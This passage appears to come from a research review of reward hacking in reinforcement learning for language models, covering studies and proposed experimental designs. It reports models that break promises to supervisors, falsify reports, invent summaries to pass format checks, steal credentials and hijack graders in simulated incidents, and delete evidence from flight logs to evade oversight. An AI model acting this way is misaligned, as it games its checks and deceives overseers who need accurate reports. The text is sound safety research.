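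The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish the work only by using it. One set of documents presented a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
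|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so the change from a 16-point gap to a 78-point gap is far too large to be chance. A second task, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern. But all the checkpoints come from one training run. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, which could explain the change, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none that accounted for it.

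The late checkpoint's 9% shows that the model mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a convincing change in what the grader rewards can greatly improve behavior. But the 87% shows that little of that honesty would remain if the model believed the next grader was different.

It is less clear that flawed environments cause reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with editable tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of GPT-OSS-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The synthetic documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something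 more general than those exploits. However, neither this comparison nor the o3 run includes a copy of the model trained for equally long on sound graders. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward, in which case models could learn to do it even in perfect environments.

### Hacks on tasks outside training

Training in hackable environments can also lead a model to exploit flaws it has never seen. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They then placed it in simulations of recent security incidents. In one, the model attacked its package manager, stole credentials, tried to fetch an answer key from Hugging Face and attempted to hijack the grader. The checkpoint it was trained from never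 carried out unauthorized attacks in these simulations. However, the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or did not reward misbehavior.

We would expect this behavior from a reward-seeking model, and it makes it hard to verify that a late repair has worked. The researchers note that ordinary alignment evaluations would barely reveal the problem. The starting checkpoint is also an imperfect comparison, because the trained model had undergone more reinforcement learning in addition to being exposed to flawed graders.

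Other reinforcement learning experiments found narrower transfer. The copies of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack on a varied set of coding tasks also tried to hack much more often on several unfamiliar tests. But they often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed. In a maze task, they rarely searched the file system for the reward function, though they gamed it the few times they found it. These models had apparently learned a set of exploits and some readiness to use them, but only a weak tendency to look for new ones. Fixing the flaws a model already knows how to exploit would therefore protect better against these models than against Anthropic's.

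Much of the other evidence on transfer comes from models trained to imitate written examples, with no grader rewarding their own attempts. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on toy conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games its evaluation. The models then hacked on new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some became misaligned in other ways.

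In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on hacks that caused only minor harm and tested it on tasks where a hack required serious harm. Its rate of successful hacks on those tasks rose from 28% to 78%. In a typical scenario, the model controls a drone that earns a point for every hot spot it finds in a burned warehouse. The drone carries a welding torch, so the model can create hot spots and then delete the torch from the flight log. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on tasks without oversight, its success rate on hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

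These increases may be this large partly because fine-tuning gave the model practice with the format. All the tasks share a structure, and each prompt explains how the score works, so fine-tuning could have both taught the model how to win at this kind of puzzle and made it more willing to do harm. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model usually has to infer how its grader works.

Studies that fine-tune models to imitate hacks may underestimate how hard it is to remove a hack learned through reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* compares the two kinds of training in four small environments with loopholes. In one, the model can alter an exposed score, and in another it can raise an automatic metric by copying text. Models found such exploits without being instructed to, carried them to other tasks in limited ways, and passed them on to other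 models that imitated their answers. In several cases, the exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had learned them by imitation.

### Gaming a specification in deployment

If a deployed model games its instructions, the tendency has carried over from training, since no grader rewards it any longer. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for this in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In a customer service setting, the model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and it counts as gaming the instruction if it withholds the link more often from angry customers. In a data-entry setting, one of the articles the model has to summarize is missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw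 that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

The most relevant results come from four pairs of open models, where each pair is the same model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model gamed its instructions more often after this training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the tendency being strongest on tasks that resemble those in training.

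The OLMo pair had the smallest increase. Its earlier model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have acquired some of the tendency to hack from them.

Greater skill could explain part of the increase, because some earlier models made too little progress on complicated tasks such as data entry to have a chance to hack them. The comparison also can't show whether the reasoning training used flawed graders.

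These settings also don't show how models behave when nothing is grading them. Many of the prompts mention a rating, a sales quota or a test, and one tells the model which wrong answer the grader will reward. They resemble a new environment with a new flaw to exploit more than a conversation without a grader, where the model Anthropic deliberately trained to hack looked harmless. A company that deploys a coding agent creates such an environment whenever it asks the agent to make the tests pass.

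### Repairing before or after the habit forms

Beigi and colleagues' experiment showed that sound graders can suppress hacking in a model that has already learned it. In *Countdown-Code*, penalizing detected hacks also let the model's true score recover and keep improving. A developer who repairs an environment late should therefore expect much less hacking in it.

Removing the habit completely is harder, because training has fewer failed hacks to discourage as the habit becomes rare. In a run with 256 attempts per step, a model that hacks 3% of the time produces about eight failed hacks per step. If it hacks once in 10,000 attempts, it produces one about every 39 steps. Unless learning from honest work also suppresses the habit, a weak tendency to hack can survive a long period of good behavior and grow again if a later grader rewards it.

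Højmark and colleagues also raise the possibility that training against misbehavior changes only a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model would then behave well wherever it thought the new rules applied. They didn't retrain their models on sound graders, so this is a conjecture. The result from Beigi and colleagues is consistent with it, but also with the simpler explanation that 80 steps were too few.

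To decide between these accounts, researchers could vary how long a model trains in the repaired environment before they reintroduce the flaw. Suppose the model relapses in 22 steps after 80 steps of repaired training. If, after 800 steps, it takes as long to start hacking as a model that never hacked, the habit wears away. If it still relapses in about 22 steps, the habit does not wear away. The test should also include flaws that the model has never exploited, because training could remove one hack but leave the tendency to look for others.

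Until someone runs that experiment, early repair is the safer choice. A developer who finds the flaw late can still go back to a checkpoint from before the habit formed and train again in the repaired environment. Anthropic did something similar when it discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The longer a flaw goes unnoticed, the more training a developer has to throw away, so it makes sense to test checkpoints on hackable tasks throughout a run.

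## Why removing exploits cannot cleanly separate incentives from dispositions

Suppose a lab fixes a flaw that its model has been exploiting, and the hacking stops. We would expect this whether the model learned the exploit from the grader or training selected a behavior it already had from pretraining, because the exploit no longer earns reward in either case. The result therefore doesn't show that bad incentives, rather than the model's disposition, caused the hacking.

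Counting attempts instead of successes doesn't solve the problem if training continues after the repair. In the filter example, strong reward from the flawed grader left the model with 11.1% false positives. If the grader is repaired to reject those wrong answers too, the same formula gives 100% correct answers, even though it describes only selection from a prior.

If a model stops hacking after a lab removes an exploit, the lab can conclude only that the hacking depended on the exploit being available. The lab would learn more if the model kept trying the removed exploit through long further training, because the current reward could not be sustaining those attempts.

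### Two causes that don't add up

An invented example shows why the question "how much was the grader and how much was the prior?" may have no answer. A lab trains four copies of a model. Two start with a receptive prior, which means that they know some exploits and occasionally try them, and two start with an unreceptive one. These are the final shares of attempts that hack successfully:

| | Leaky grader | Sound grader |
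|---|---|---|
| Receptive prior | 60% | 0% |
| Unreceptive prior | 5% | 0% |

Repairing the grader lowers the rate from 60% to zero. Changing only the prior lowers it by 55 percentage points, to 5%. These reductions overlap because 55 of the points require both the leaky grader and the receptive prior, so either change removes them. The reductions therefore can't be treated as separate shares of the original 60 points, since they add up to 115.

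Starting from the 0% in the bottom right corner doesn't help. Making the grader leaky first adds 5 points, and switching to the receptive prior then adds 55. Changing the prior first adds nothing, and the leaky grader then adds 60. We could average the two orders and assign 32.5 points to the grader and 27.5 to the prior, but this is only a convention, and the split would change if the lab had compared the receptive prior with one that led to 40% hacking instead of 5%.

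How important each cause appears also depends on what varies in the sample. Differences in hacking would come entirely from the priors among labs that all use leaky graders, and entirely from the graders among labs that all start with receptive priors. Each finding would be correct for its own sample.

Even the 5% may depend on when the lab stops training. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present hacking as acceptable. Nearly every run with these documents was hacking after 10 to 15 of the 24 steps, sooner and more reliably than without them. But among the runs that learned to hack, the final hacking rate was about 100% with or without the documents. The prior therefore seems to matter much more halfway through training than at the end.

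Repeated runs of one recipe can also differ by chance, so much that Deng and colleagues trained ten copies for each of the eight recipes in their main test. In a two-by-two experiment with one run per cell, a model that started hacking late by chance could look like one whose prior was unreceptive to hacking.

### What a repair hides

Two models can have similar hack rates after a change of grader but differ in how well they can explain the exploits. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to complete tests, it mostly stopped hacking but could still explain the exploits. They gave another copy random rewards instead. Its hack rate fell almost as far, to between 4 and 7%, but its ability to explain the exploits also fell back toward that of an honest model. They returned only the copy trained on complete tests to the flawed grader, so it is unknown whether the other would have relapsed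 more slowly.

The way researchers count hacks can also make the result of a repair almost certain in advance. Lyu and colleagues say that an exploit has taken hold when accepted wrong answers of that type rise by at least 5 percentage points. One of their judges, xVerify, accepted each standard exploit string on at most 0.4% of problems. No exploit took hold in the six runs with this judge, but even a model that wrote "{" every time would have stayed below the threshold. Counting the exploit patterns whether or not the judge accepted them would have better measured the model's tendency to produce them.

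A measured rate of zero also covers only the exploits that someone can recognize. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors. A lab that closes every known opening and then watches the reward therefore can't tell whether the model has stopped hacking or has moved to an unknown exploit. The zeros in the invented table are true by assumption, but a real lab can call its grader sound only as far as its audits support that.

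Incentives and dispositions are even harder to separate when the same detector is used to punish hacks and to count them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model judge that examined submissions that passed their tests and set the reward to zero if it found a successful hack. This should reduce the hacks the judge recognizes, but hacks it misses still earn full reward. Deng and colleagues warn that using a monitor in this way can teach a model to disguise its hacking. Confirming that hacking has fallen therefore requires a separate audit with a different method.

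### What else a repair changes

A repair can change which honest attempts earn reward as well as which hacks do. When Zhang compared leaky and repaired tests, the two sets shared no tests on 313 of 378 tasks. Across all runs with the extra tests, 987 of 70,431 rewarded programs (1.4%) would have failed the original tests. The repair therefore removed many loopholes but may also have introduced a few.

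Removing false rewards can also leave a model with nothing to learn from on some tasks. Zhang examined groups of attempts in which some programs passed the original tests and others failed. On the leakiest tasks, only 14.9% of these groups contained a program that also passed the extra tests, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no measured leak. If a repaired grader rejected every program that failed the extra tests, about 85% of these groups on the leakiest tasks would have no passing program, and GRPO would get no training signal from them. Training would then concentrate on other tasks, which could change the model's behavior even if removing the reward for hacks had no effect of its own.

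After a repair, developers have to find out why a task has no successes. For the Beam model, judges examined groups of attempts with no successes to decide whether the task was difficult, its requirements were unclear, its environment was broken or its grading had failed.

Developers also tend to make several repairs at once. In the training runs that *Maco-RL* (2026) describes, models retrieved fixes from the project's history or copied finished code from a build folder. The developers removed the history that revealed the fixes, along with build files, installed copies of the project and parallel source folders, and protected the test files. But an agent might have used an installed copy legitimately, to see how the software behaves. If hacking fell after all these changes, we would not know which of them had reduced it or whether they had also made honest work harder.

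### Priors that contain old flaws

A model's prior can itself depend on graders, because its training data may include work that earlier graders wrongly accepted. In *Countdown-Code*, the hacks in the fine-tuning data came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution. They stayed in the data because the checker accepted them. The flawed checker had thus affected the other models' priors before their reinforcement learning began.

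Removing those hacks from the data largely prevented hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its true success rate reached about 78%, higher than with any measure the researchers tried during reinforcement learning. This could count as changing the prior, since reinforcement learning started from a different model, or as repairing a grader, since wrong solutions were no longer accepted. If o4-mini had learned to cheat from flaws in its own training environments, then a hack that one model learned from its incentives would have become part of another model's prior.

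Web text can pass on old flaws in the same way, since it includes descriptions of hacks and code written by earlier models. Jose and Stastny's documents sped up hacking, but they made up half of the training mix at that stage, so their effect is weak evidence about ordinary web text. Still, when some researchers attribute a hack to the prior and others attribute it to flawed environments, both may be right, since flaws in earlier environments can shape the prior.

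A model can also become more likely to hack when every training label is correct, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They collected answers from a model whose prompt encouraged hacking, discarded the hacks, and trained the model on the remaining answers without that prompt. The model then hacked more, even on tasks of the same kind. About half of the reasoning in the training examples mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model may have learned to focus on tests from honest answers. Although the experiment used imitation training rather than reinforcement learning, it shows that hacking after training does not prove that a grader rewarded hacks.

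### Sampling the model before reinforcement learning

Researchers can narrow down these explanations by running the starting model on the same tasks. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two possibilities. Either the earlier model already hacks and reinforcement learning fails to correct it, or reinforcement learning creates new hacking. The paper compares the models before and after reinforcement learning on individual samples. Hacks were more common among samples whose reward had risen than among all samples, so hacks contributed disproportionately to the gains. In one experiment with questions about charts, where the reward depended only on correct format, reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

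This comparison shows where the extra reward came from, but a hack that is new on one sample may be one that the earlier model used on others. Researchers therefore also have to compare types of hack and treat both models' answers the same way. Zhang found that base models already made most of the trained models' characteristic errors, but this result depended on comparing only suspect programs from both. Among all the base models' samples, the same wrong outputs were rarer on all 11 tasks, so without this filter, training would seem to have created errors that the grader had only selected.

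### Changing the prior and the grader separately

A direct test of the interaction has to vary the starting model and the grader independently. Li and colleagues point out that their own main experiment did not do this. When they changed which wrong answers the grader accepted, they also changed the examples that the base model had learned from. Wrong answers did gradually better as more prompts accepted them, but either change could have contributed. They then froze the base model for each random seed and varied only the grader. The rise became abrupt, and at the standard step size, training suppressed all wrong answers except those that every prompt accepted.

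Lyu and colleagues' seeding avoided this problem. With their most vulnerable judge and hard problems, an exploit took hold in all three runs that started from seeded models and in none of the three that started from unseeded ones, which isolates the effect of the prior. Comparing two judges that trained the same seeded models isolates the effect of the judge. On hard problems, an exploit took hold in all three runs with one judge but in only one of three with the other, which accepted the winning patterns less often. Oddly, the judge that the models exploited more was the more accurate of the two on ordinary answers.

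### Testing both models on planted openings

Another experimental design trains one copy of a model with sound graders and another with exploitable ones, then gives both the same chances to hack. This can reveal a tendency that an environment without exploits would hide. *Steering RL Training* used this design with Qwen3-4B. The hacking rate was 79% after training with exploitable graders and about 0% after training with sound ones. This shows that rewarding the exploit mattered for this model, though the test offered nearly the same exploit as the training.

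*Countdown-Code* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the open checker, then tested it for a different exploit on ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. Among the programs that passed those tests, 38% cheated, mostly by hardcoding the expected outputs, compared with 3% for the original model. A large penalty for hacking during training reduced the share to 15%. But a penalized hack still earned at least a quarter of the full reward, so the grader was still not sound.

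The starting model should take the same test. Suppose it hacks in 10% of attempts, the copy trained on sound graders also hacks in 10%, and the copy trained on leaky graders hacks in 60%. The leaky graders would then have caused the rise. If the copy trained on sound graders instead hacked in 50%, most of the rise would have occurred without any reward for hacking.

The test also has to run long enough for hacking to appear. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and access to a hidden file containing the solution. They often played several games before first using the file, so a single-game test would often have missed the hacking. Since the memory also encourages repeated hacking, researchers should clear it between runs and record when the first hack occurs.

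Researchers must also avoid selecting models by the result they want to measure. *Is It Thinking or Cheating* (2025) trained models in environments with loopholes until they earned more reward than models trained without loopholes, and only then called them hacking models. This works for testing a detector, which was the paper's purpose, but it can't show how often an environment with loopholes produces a hacking model. The paper's rule for individual answers is more useful here. It counts an answer as a hack if the answer earns the reward only while the loophole exists, so nobody has to judge what the model intended.

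### Repairing flaws that the model never uses

A placebo repair, which fixes only flaws the model never exploits, would show how much of a fall in hacking comes from the side effects of repairing an environment. Researchers would match these flaws with the ones the model does exploit, by type of flaw, difficulty of the task and size of the repair. They would then train one copy of the model with only the unexploited flaws fixed, another with only the exploited flaws fixed, and a third with no repairs. If hacking ended at 60% without repairs, 40% after the placebo and 0% after the real repair, side effects alone would be enough to remove 20 percentage points.

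Lyu and colleagues came close to this placebo design in two runs, where they blocked a pattern that the model had not learned to exploit. Li and colleagues' two matched repairs don't come close to it, because their base model already gave both kinds of wrong answer. A placebo also can't measure how much the prior matters, because it leaves the prior unchanged.

### Which comparisons are missing

The table shows how fully existing experiments cover the four cells of the invented example. Where researchers used only one starting model, that model counts as receptive if it learned to hack.

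| Experiment | Receptive prior, leaky grader | Unreceptive prior, leaky grader | Receptive prior, sound grader | Unreceptive prior, sound grader | Later test on planted openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, hard problems | Exploit in 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs, successes only | Empty | No |
| *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80–90% at peak | Near 0% | Partial penalties only | Empty | Yes, but no model from a sound grader |
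| Jose and Stastny | About 100% in runs that learned | About 100% in runs that learned, with hints | Trained | Trained, with hints | No, tested for other misbehavior |
| *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B | About 79% | Empty | About 0% | Empty | Yes, similar opening |
| Beigi and colleagues | 40% before the repair | Empty | 3% after the repair | Empty | Yes, same openings restored |
| Zhang | Empty | No active exploits found | Empty | Trained, exploits not counted | No |

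None of these experiments combines all four cells with a later test on planted exploits. The cell with an unreceptive prior and a sound grader is needed to find out whether reinforcement learning on sound graders makes a model more willing to hack when it later gets the chance, even though little hacking is expected in that cell during training.

Jose and Stastny came closest, because they trained models with and without the documents, both in environments with exploits and in environments where the exploits had been fixed. But their prompts described the exploits to every model, including those trained without the documents. Repeating the experiment without those hints, and then testing all four kinds of model on exploits they had never seen, would provide most of the missing evidence.
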